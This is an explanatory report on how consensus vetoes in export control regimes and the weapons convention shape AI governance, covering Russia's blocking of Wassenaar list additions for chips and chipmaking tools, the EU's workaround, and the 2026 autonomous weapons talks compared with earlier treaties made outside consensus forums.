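# Building AI governance agreements when a rival state can veto decisions in existing forums

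## Which forums could govern AI, and who can block them?

AI governance is the laws, agreements and institutions that governments and companies use to steer how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it happens inside countries, but some problems cross borders. A government that stops selling advanced AI chips to a buyer achieves little if another country supplies equivalent chips, and an army that gives up a type of weapon may still face opponents who use it. So governments seek international agreements, usually starting with the bodies that already deal with dangerous technology.

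Many forums discuss AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a United Nations advisory body that found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, but no comprehensive and representative framework for coordinating global policy. Far fewer forums are equipped to restrict trade in hardware or outlaw a weapon. The main ones decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule, and sometimes it is the government the others hoped to restrain.

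### Why consensus amounts to a veto

Under a consensus rule, a body adopts a decision only if no member objects. Members do not vote, so they cannot outvote an objector. In a body of 42 states, one state can block a proposal that the other 41 support. A state that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can stay silent, which is why consensus bodies can reach decisions even when some members have reservations.

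When a member vetoes a change, existing controls stay in force but new ones aren't added. Cancelled meetings had much the same effect on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates exports of conventional arms and related technology. The pandemic forced it to cancel its 2020 meetings, so its 2019 lists stayed in force, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Wassenaar Arrangement*. An unchanged list may be tolerable for tanks, but chip performance changes a lot in a couple of years, so a list of chips soon goes out of date.

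The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) needs the agreement of every current member for all its decisions, including procedural ones and whom to admit. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests majority or two-thirds votes for some procedural matters, because one state can now hold up a new member or an update to the control list for political reasons.

A veto matters even in bodies whose commitments have no legal force. Members of the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological materials, take on no legally binding obligations, according to the group's *Introduction*, so any of them could ignore an objection and control an item on its own authority. But the objector can still block a common decision, which would provide a shared technical text and the expectation that every member will put it into law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group,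 for instance, expects its participants to abide by everything they agree by consensus. Many outside countries copy the lists too. A blocked item therefore stays out of dozens of legal systems, and supporters have to add it one country at a time.

The Wassenaar plenary, the annual meeting of all members, decides the text of the control list and takes every decision by consensus, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. Any member can therefore block a revision. The NTI page says there is no such veto because governments may choose whether to follow the agreed restrictions, but that discretion covers how a state applies the list, not the list's text. NTI's own chronology records that the 2024 plenary failed to reach consensus on quantum computing.

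### From a control list to an export licence

An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree which goods to license and on what criteria, then implement the agreement through national law. Their control list is a technical list of the equipment, software and technology that need an export licence. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine for cleaning silicon wafers helps to make chips that can end up in a phone or a missile.

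In the Wassenaar Arrangement, national experts work through proposed changes to the list of controlled items during the year. The plenary adopts the changes, usually in December, and the new list is published on the Arrangement's website. Each government then writes the changes into its own law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* sets out. Only this last step binds exporters, who must then apply to their own government for permission to ship a listed item abroad.

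The European Union also keeps one dual-use list for all its member states. In September 2026 the European Commission updated that list to match decisions three regimes made in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The additions included equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, and some advanced computing circuits. The update also covered additional commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar, so an item's inclusion does not prove that all 42 Wassenaar members agreed to it.

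List entries are narrow and numerical. The MTCR's strictest category covers any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members apply a strong presumption against exporting one. Most listed goods are treated less strictly. A licence requirement means that the government reviews an export before deciding whether to allow it. The WTO chapter *Australia Group*, written by the group's secretariat, explains that members refuse an export only where they have a particular concern that the buyer will divert it to weapons.

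The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the other export control regimes leave decisions on individual licence applications to each government. This limits what a hostile member can do, because even if Russia keeps a chip off the Wassenaar list, the Netherlands can still refuse to approve a shipment.

Three of the regimes (Wassenaar is the exception) describe some form of no-undercut rule. Once one member has refused an export and notified the rest, the others commit to consult that member before approving essentially the same export, though they may still approve it afterwards. The rule does not address backfill, in which suppliers outside the regime sell what its members refuse to sell.

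"Catch-all" controls partly make up for gaps in a control list. They require a licence even for an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for the weapons the group tries to control. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime agreed to such controls in 2003, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did so in 2004. The controls depend on some knowledge or suspicion about the end use, so they probably help less with AI chips, which a buyer can put to almost any purpose.

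### Who belongs to which regime

Four regimes cover most of the relevant issues. They differ in their members and in which states can block a decision. Years in brackets show when each member joined.

| Regime | Founded | Subject | Members | Russia | China | India | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use items | 48 | Yes (founder) | Yes (2004) | No | Yes (founder) |
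| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons materials and equipment | 43 | No | No | Yes (2018) | Yes (founder) |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 | Yes (1995) | No | Yes (2016) | Yes (founder) |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | 42 | Yes (founder) | No | Yes (2017) | Yes (founder) |

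The Australia Group (2026) confirmed after its June plenary that it has 43 members, comprising 42 countries and the European Union. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, dates the Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1974, the year of the Indian nuclear test that prompted it, while the group itself gives 1975.

Wassenaar matters most for AI hardware because its dual-use list has categories for electronics and computers. Russia is a member and can veto its decisions. China is not a member, so it cannot veto a Wassenaar control on chips, but it has not promised to apply one either. China applied in the 2000s to join the three regimes it is still outside, including Wassenaar, according to a June 2026 analysis by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The applications stalled because existing members, who admit new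 states by consensus, worried about China's record on weapons proliferation, and China's interest then faded.

### The weapons convention and the General Assembly

The established forum for rules on what states may do with AI in war is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. The treaty has 128 member states, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They include Russia, China, India and the United States, and they have spent years discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

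The convention also works by consensus, so one government can prevent the others from negotiating a protocol there, even though the protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

The UN General Assembly can decide by vote, and no state has a veto there, unlike in the Security Council, where the five permanent members do. The UN Charter gives each of the Assembly's 193 members one vote and requires a two-thirds majority on important questions and a simple majority on the rest. In September 2024, Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, a declaration whose annex on digital technology covers AI, but a large majority voted not to consider the amendment. In a body that requires consensus, Russia's objection could have blocked the declaration.

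UN General Assembly resolutions on matters like AI governance are only recommendations, so a state that loses the vote can carry on as before. The Assembly can also start negotiations on a treaty, but the treaty will bind only the states that join it.

### Supply controls and safety limits

Governments want two rather different things from these forums, and a veto does not damage both equally.

Supply controls deny or set conditions on access to AI chips, chipmaking tools or models. The US Commerce Department issued one in November 2026 and needed no forum's approval to do so. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in a group of countries that includes China. It also requires licences for advanced chips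 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that someone will pass them on.

Safety limits are rules that restrict how the parties themselves build or use AI, such as a ban on weapons that choose human targets on their own or a cap on the capability of the systems they train.

An older pairing of the same kind covers chemical weapons. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention give up the weapons. The Australia Group's members, all parties to that convention, also license exports of ingredients and equipment that others could use to make them.

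Suppliers can impose a supply control without the consent of the state it targets. If that state or a friendly one vetoes the control in a regime, the suppliers lose their common list and perhaps some of their partners, which leaves gaps that goods can flow through. But the willing suppliers can still act, and if they hold enough of the market, the control may work nearly as well. Much depends on whether the supply chain has a chokepoint, a stage held by so few suppliers that they can cut off everyone else. States outside the West can hold chokepoints too. Bromley and Maletta describe how China has turned its export controls on critical minerals into one.

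If states get around a veto to agree on a safety limit, the objecting state is still free to exceed it. If that state is a leading AI power, the supporters then have to decide whether to follow the limit without it, and some may refuse.

### Agreements that leave the objector out

States that give up on a consensus body have several alternatives. One is a plurilateral agreement, which some members of a wider group make among themselves and usually leave open to others that accept the same obligations. For example, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement binds only the members that have joined it, and the rest may apply to join.

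A minilateral coalition is a small group chosen because its members have the capabilities the task needs. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) started as one in 1987, when the seven rich industrial countries of the G7 agreed to restrict missile technology. It later grew to 35 members, including Russia, and each new member gained a veto.

Parallel national controls are matching controls that several states adopt under their own laws, without a new group or a formal decision by any regime. With quantum computers, for example, Wassenaar's members discussed controls, several major list proposals failed there after 2022, and governments then adopted quantum controls nationally and in the EU, as SIPRI describes.

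### Which state is the rival?

"Rival" here means whichever state the others want to bypass, so it depends on whose perspective we take. For supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the rivals were the United States and Russia, which opposed a negotiating mandate at the weapons convention's review conference, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

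India failed to get the consensus it needed to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2016, according to WorldECR's *India joins the Australia Group* (2018). Most press accounts said China was the chief objector, on the ground that India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brockmann and Héau report that Chinese diplomats, for their part, complain at the UN that the export control regimes unduly restrict exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes.

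For most Western members of the export control regimes, the rival is Russia. It belongs to three of the four regimes and has vetoed additions to control lists. Bromley and Maletta consider this arguably the most significant problem the regimes now face.

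## How has Russia's veto affected controls on AI hardware?

Since 2022, Russia's veto has kept several technologies that matter for AI off the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, although members have still agreed to smaller changes. Governments have since controlled many of those technologies on their own authority, so the veto's main effects have been delay and the loss of a shared text. But the Arrangement was slow even before Russia started blocking proposals, so some of the delay would have happened anyway.

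### From proposal to control

A proposal begins with one government. In the United States, Commerce official Thea Kendler (2023) told Congress, the Commerce Department works on proposals with other agencies, including the State Department's non-proliferation bureau. Wassenaar's Experts Group then works on the wording and numerical thresholds until the plenary, which has met in Vienna in late November or early December every year since 2022.

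The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December and the new lists were published the next day, according to the European Studies Unit's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). The steps before and after publication take longer. There is normally one plenary a year, so a proposal that fails in December must wait another year. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

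Governments then have to change their own laws. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the regimes' 2023 decisions took effect in the EU on 8 November 2024. That was more than eleven months after the 2023 Wassenaar plenary. At that pace, a chip control proposed by a government in early 2027 might not bind a Dutch exporter until late 2030, even if no member vetoed it.

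### What Russia blocked and what it let through

Wassenaar's members negotiate in private, and the chair's public statement after each plenary lists only what they agreed. Evidence about blocked proposals therefore comes from officials' remarks and from the controls that governments later adopted on their own. This evidence is much better for some technologies than for others.

The clearest case of Russia's veto affecting controls involves quantum computers, which are not AI hardware. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. Brockmann and Héau trace the report to a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls.

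The evidence on chipmaking equipment is a prediction by the Dutch trade minister. In March 2023 the minister announced national controls on tools for making advanced chips and indicated that the Netherlands would also propose new controls at Wassenaar, but thought consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. The Dutch position matters a lot for AI because the Dutch company ASML makes the world's leading lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

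It is unclear who proposed controls on advanced chips and on additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). In September 2025 the European Commission added both to the EU's own control list, along with quantum computers and chipmaking tools. A European Parliament research briefing presented the update as a way to sidestep Russia's veto, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). However, the update mixed blocked items with ordinary ones, such as peptide synthesisers, which fall within the field of the Australia Group, where Russia has no seat. So an item's appearance in the update doesn't prove that Russia vetoed it.

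It is easier to establish what members did adopt, using the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and the matching statements on outcomes for 2023 (2023), 2024 (2024) and 2025 (2025).

| Technology | Who proposed a control | Evidence of a block | What members still adopted nearby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum computers | United States | Estevez's remarks; later EU listing | Nothing in the chairs' statements |
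| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands (announced plan) | The Dutch minister's prediction; later EU listing | New controls on equipment for making certain electronic components (2023); a clarified entry on coated wafers (2024) |
| Advanced chips | Unclear | Later EU listing | Updated entries on high-performance computers (2022) and electronic equipment (2023) |
| Additive manufacturing | Unclear | Later EU listing | New controls on technology for making metal alloy powders (2024) |

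Outside these fields, members agreed in 2022 to control supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and in 2024 they added sub-orbital spacecraft. The 2025 statement is the only one of the four that lists no new controls. That year members revised existing entries on items such as lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statements give examples rather than full lists, so the chair may have left out a small addition. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, chaired by South Korea. The Arrangement had announced no outcome by 5 December.

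The updates to computer entries probably did less to control AI hardware than they seem to. The EU's version of the list, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), uses a measure called "adjusted peak performance", which is based on how fast a computer adds and multiplies numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientific simulations often need that precision, but AI models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip can be excellent for AI and still score modestly. Controlling AI chips properly requires a new kind of entry, and a veto blocks that sort of change.

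### Why Russia objects

Members don't have to justify their objections, so outsiders have to infer much of what they believe about Russia's motives. According to CSIS, Russia sees its seat as a mark of international status and wants to ensure the Arrangement is not directed against it. It also uses the seat to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

Russia's obstruction can also be read as retaliation. The European Studies Unit's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024), which summarises an October 2023 expert meeting in Belgium, describes it as a response to sanctions from many of the regimes' members. Brockmann and Héau report that in 2023 Russia also prevented agreement on future chairs and plenary statements in the regimes it belongs to. This fits the retaliation reading because neither decision would have restricted any technology.

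At Wassenaar itself, Russia seems to have used its veto fairly selectively. Members agreed on a public statement every year from 2022 to 2025, and they accepted Italy, Japan and South Korea as successive chairs, although all three restrict exports to Russia. Russia could easily have blocked some of these decisions if it only wanted to punish its opponents.

Russia may also object because a longer Wassenaar list would mean more licence checks on the indirect routes through which it still gets Western components. According to a European Parliament briefing described by WorldECR, these components pass through intermediaries in places like China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. New list entries would affect this trade because they cover exports to almost every destination. They would barely change direct sales to Russia from the 39 members of a coalition that already applies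 substantially similar export restrictions to it.

### How much of the delay is Russia's doing?

The Wassenaar Arrangement was already behind schedule when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The pandemic had kept members from holding a plenary between 2019 and late 2022, so they missed two annual rounds.

Emerging technologies are also hard to write controls for. By 2023 members had been discussing them for several years, and Brockmann and Héau note that an entry can be partly out of date before members agree on it. The experts who met in Belgium said that with older weapons technology, officials could often pick out a few items that a weapons programme could not do without. They doubted that such items are as easy to identify for quantum computing and surveillance software.

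In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments", according to SIPRI. American officials had been behind the quantum proposals, so their absence may have left fewer proposals to discuss. The restrictions came too late to explain the failures of 2022 to 2024, but they might partly explain why the 2025 statement lists no new controls. The public record doesn't show how much of that year's result was due to the restrictions and how much to Russia's veto.

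In the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the European Commission attributed the small number of changes across the regimes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour, which had made it difficult to reach agreement.

The same memorandum probably contains the best evidence that the veto was decisive for particular items. On 23 May 2025 the EU's member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Twenty-six of the 27 belong to Wassenaar, so well over half of its 42 members had agreed on what to control. If technical questions had been the obstacle, these governments would have struggled to agree too.

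This doesn't show that Russia was the only objector. Members such as India or South Africa might also have had doubts, but had no need to voice them once Russia had objected. Without Russia's veto, fewer items might have passed than critics of the veto assume.

### How a veto in Vienna reaches EU law

Wassenaar's decisions are not legally binding, yet a Russian veto there could stop the EU from updating its own law. Article 17(1) of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend the common control list by itself, but only in line with commitments that member states or the EU have accepted as members of the export control regimes or under treaties. When Russia blocked an item, the Commission had no regime decision to copy, so the EU list stayed as it was.

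The European Commission could instead propose ordinary legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) would both have to pass. The Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) acknowledged that the EU otherwise lacked the legal means to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in a few areas such as surveillance technology. Russia could therefore hold up a change to the EU's list by blocking it at Wassenaar, where Cyprus, an EU member, had no seat and so no vote.

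Individual EU countries could still impose controls, but these were easier to evade because goods move freely within the EU. In an example from the European Commission, a Spanish company that cannot export a product from Spain could sell it to a customer in a member state without the same control, and the customer could then legally export it. Some member states also had no legal basis for adopting such controls.

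In 2025 the Commission bypassed Russia's veto by relying on commitments member states had declared in May, without waiting for Wassenaar to adopt the items.

Countries that don't tie their export control lists to the regimes are less exposed to Russia's veto. The United States, for example, restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 without any regime decision. Non-members that follow the Wassenaar list by choice are also less exposed, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, according to CSIS. Taiwan matters most here because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

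### Is the Wassenaar Arrangement dead?

Critics were dismissing the Arrangement within a year or so of the invasion. In 2023 researchers at SWP, a German foreign policy institute, referred to its "freeze". Kevin Wolf (2023), an American export control lawyer and former Commerce official, urged the US Senate to support a new regime, partly to cover items that existing regimes could not address with Russia as a member. CSIS called the Arrangement ineffective, citing its slow decisions and lack of any way to expel a member.

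The Wassenaar Arrangement is still active, despite claims that it is dead. Members have changed its control list at every plenary since 2022. In *General Debate Statement*, György Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, described the lists as a global standard and said that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and revisions to entries such as parachutes do little to address concerns about AI chips.

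In SIPRI's reply to the critics, Bromley and Maletta point out that members discussed semiconductors, additive manufacturing and quantum computers at Wassenaar before governments controlled them nationally and in the EU. They add that proposals for alternative arrangements have won little support, which they take as a sign that the regimes do something that is hard to replace.

The argument holds up fairly well for the EU list. In its White Paper, the Commission set out to add the items that member states had supported inside the regimes and that Russia, in particular, had blocked, so officials' work on those proposals was not wasted. VDMA, an industry association representing more than 3,600 engineering companies, mostly German, called on Wassenaar members to implement the proposals they had discussed, whether or not Russia vetoed them.

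The argument is weaker for chips and the tools that make them. The United States wrote its October 2022 rules on its own, and the Dutch government announced its national controls before taking the idea to Wassenaar. National policy came first in both cases, so it is hard to credit the regime with the result. Even for quantum computers, where discussions did come first, governments might have acted without them.

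For AI hardware, the Wassenaar Arrangement has become mainly a place where officials compare drafts, while governments make the important decisions elsewhere. The drafting still helps exporters and licensing officers because it lets a dozen countries describe the same machine in the same words. Russia can't stop that work by objecting at the December plenary. But the work depends on the countries with the most advanced technology sending their experts, so a prolonged American absence could damage what remains of the Arrangement more than the veto has.

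## When consensus blocks a weapons treaty, can the majority negotiate elsewhere?

The majority can negotiate elsewhere, and governments have done so at least four times since 1996, for treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear tests. But some of the strongest military powers usually stay out of the resulting treaty. Their absence matters more for a weapons treaty than for an export control, because other states cannot give up Russia's weapons for it.

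In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to open negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Supporters of a treaty must now decide whether to negotiate one elsewhere.

### Twelve years of talks

States adopted the weapons convention in 1980. Its newest protocol, on explosives left behind after fighting, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

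The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Several dozen states soon wanted to negotiate a ban, but Russia blocked the necessary consensus, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for a treaty at the 2021 review conference, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The conference could agree only to hold ten more days of expert talks the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

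In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more specific job of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair drafted the elements and revised them from session to session. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of this text at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

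The 26 countries that spoke most often at the experts' March 2026 session were more divided. Thirteen supported a legally binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had declared no position. Russia spoke the most. Løvold (2026) writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the experts adopted their report in September, but only after Russian and American delegates had deleted or softened provisions with wide support.

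### What governments wanted in November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. In October they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. They did not specify what the protocol would prohibit. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then circulated a slower version, with 15 days of talks in 2027, another 15 in 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028.

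On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the weapons convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had voted for the Assembly's resolution on the same subject two years earlier.

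The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Fewer states have backed more specific proposals. About 130 have said at some point that they favour a legally binding instrument. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to JURIST. In October, 50 had signed a joint call for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

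Russia argued that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons and that any outcome must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Diplomats in the room accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but described the American delegates as looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But the US also suggested taking five years to settle a mandate and remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

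China, like Iran, said it supported or was open to a new protocol. China probably had to give up little to take this position. In 2018 its diplomats endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and they defined the category so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. One of their criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon once it was running.

Reports conflict on where the larger European militaries stood. France and Germany are listed among the 50 signatories of the October call, but Bot Mutiny's account of the conference lists both, along with Britain, among the states that resisted a new law and advocated a nonbinding agreement. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations but hoped for a nonbinding result, or one of the lists may be wrong. Britain's position was consistent, since it had not signed the October call. Ukraine, which uses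 more military drones than almost any other country, was among the states reported as supporting or willing to accept a protocol.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia first targeted procedure. In the week before the conference, two annual meetings on the convention's existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted to confine observers, above all the European Union, to a single slot at the end of the day, and to let any party stop that slot by complaining that a speaker had become political. EU delegations had regularly used their time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions.

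The same dispute blocked the agenda when the review conference opened on 16 November. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said delegates met informally all week and never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

They discussed the mandate anyway. Most of the drafting took place behind closed doors, and the fullest account comes from Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for the treaty. It gives this sequence:

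| When | What the draft asked states to do |
| --- | --- |
| 23 October (Schialer's draft) | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", all in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
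| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Most of these concessions came from the treaty's supporters, who were trying to bring in Russia and the United States. The last two changes addressed Russian objections. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word but did not name them, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

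The verb "elaborate" probably matters less than the nouns that went with it. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a resolution, which Russia itself sponsored, setting up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. That mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva text dropped both "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", so voluntary guidelines would fulfil it.

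The text is still a small advance on earlier mandates. The parties told their experts to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021, to formulate elements of an instrument in 2023, and now to elaborate the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward", according to Ziegler. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

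The experts will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the parties should make the text binding. Any party can veto the text or its legal form.

### Landmines and cluster munitions: a new forum

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines were in much the same position in May 1996. States had just revised the weapons convention's protocol on mines by consensus, agreeing to tighter restrictions but no ban. That October, Canada hosted a conference of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the participants by inviting them back to sign a treaty by December 1997. Governments finished the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December.

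The organisers avoided a new veto in two ways. They asked governments to endorse the aim of a ban before joining as full participants, and the rules in Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if consensus failed. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines defending South Korea. The other governments refused, and the US announced it would not sign.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets that often fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. When the weapons convention's 2006 review conference could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway immediately announced its own talks. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the aim in Oslo, and 15 months later, on 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin. Bot Mutiny reports that in November 2026 Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty, also gave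 the figure of 15 months when she dismissed the American five-year proposal.

Negotiating quickly required some compromise with US allies. The cluster munitions treaty lets its parties fight alongside countries that still use the weapon, and without that clause several NATO members would probably have stayed out.

In 2011, negotiators in the old forum, the weapons convention, considered a weaker protocol backed by the United States. It would have outlawed cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. About 50 states, many of them supporters of the 2008 treaty, opposed it because they thought it would legitimise a weapon they had just banned. Any state could veto the protocol, so it failed. This left the countries with the largest stockpiles under no new limit, which is a disadvantage of splitting the negotiations in two.

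### The test ban and the arms trade: a vote in New York

Supporters with a finished text can take it to the UN General Assembly. In August 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva, partly because the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. Australia took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

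The Arms Trade Treaty took a similar route. It requires governments to refuse some arms exports, including those they know would be used for genocide. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference on 28 March 2013. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

| Treaty | Where consensus failed | Adoption | Membership | Major powers outside |
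| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmines | Weapons convention, 1996 | Oslo conference, 1997 | About 160 parties | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions | Weapons convention, 2006 | Dublin conference, 2008 | About 110 parties | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty | UN conference, 2013 | Assembly vote, 154 to 3 | About 115 parties | United States (signed only), Russia, India |
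| Nuclear test ban | Conference on Disarmament, 1996 | Assembly vote, 158 to 3 | 187 signatories; not in force | India; United States and China (signed only); Russia (withdrew its ratification in 2023) |

This route fits autonomous weapons less well than one might infer from the 163 votes. The experts have produced elements of an instrument, but not a treaty ready for the Assembly to adopt. The objectors also include two of the countries whose weapons matter most. By contrast, the United States, Russia and China all supported the test ban text in 1996, so the vote bypassed India's objection, and the states blocking the Arms Trade Treaty were not among the main arms exporters.

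The General Assembly could also open negotiations and let a majority settle the wording. It did this in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty received 122 votes in favor, but none of the nuclear-armed states took part. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Assembly as more flexible than the weapons convention. The Assembly would also admit the roughly one-third of UN members that are not parties to the convention. The exclusion of some of those states led to a protest on the conference's last day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair.

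But the October resolution asked the weapons convention to negotiate and did not propose replacing it. Some of the 163 governments might not vote for a rival process that Washington opposed.

### Did the treaties restrain states that never joined?

Weapons treaties negotiated elsewhere have influenced states that did not join to some extent, mostly where the weapon was not vital to them. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ended after the Mine Ban Treaty was agreed in 1997, although several large producers never joined. The United States stopped producing the mines that year, and in 2014 it promised to follow most of the treaty's rules outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump dropped the promise in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024, Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty.

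Cluster munitions followed a similar course. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. Yet Russia used them on a large scale in Ukraine, and then in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its stockpile. Stigma seems to have affected manufacturers and peacetime policy much more than armies at war.

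China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined in 2020, so a state can later join a treaty it did not vote for. Russia has not joined, and the United States, which signed in 2013, announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

The test ban looks most impressive, though it is not the only reason nuclear testing nearly stopped. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. From then until 2025, the only confirmed tests were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed. Testing fell this far even though the treaty has never entered into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. But Moscow, London and Washington had already stopped testing by the end of 1992, and all five established nuclear powers could rely on data from earlier tests. They could manage without more testing, and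 it is not obvious that the Russian or American armed forces see autonomous drones the same way.

### The landmine treaty withdrawals

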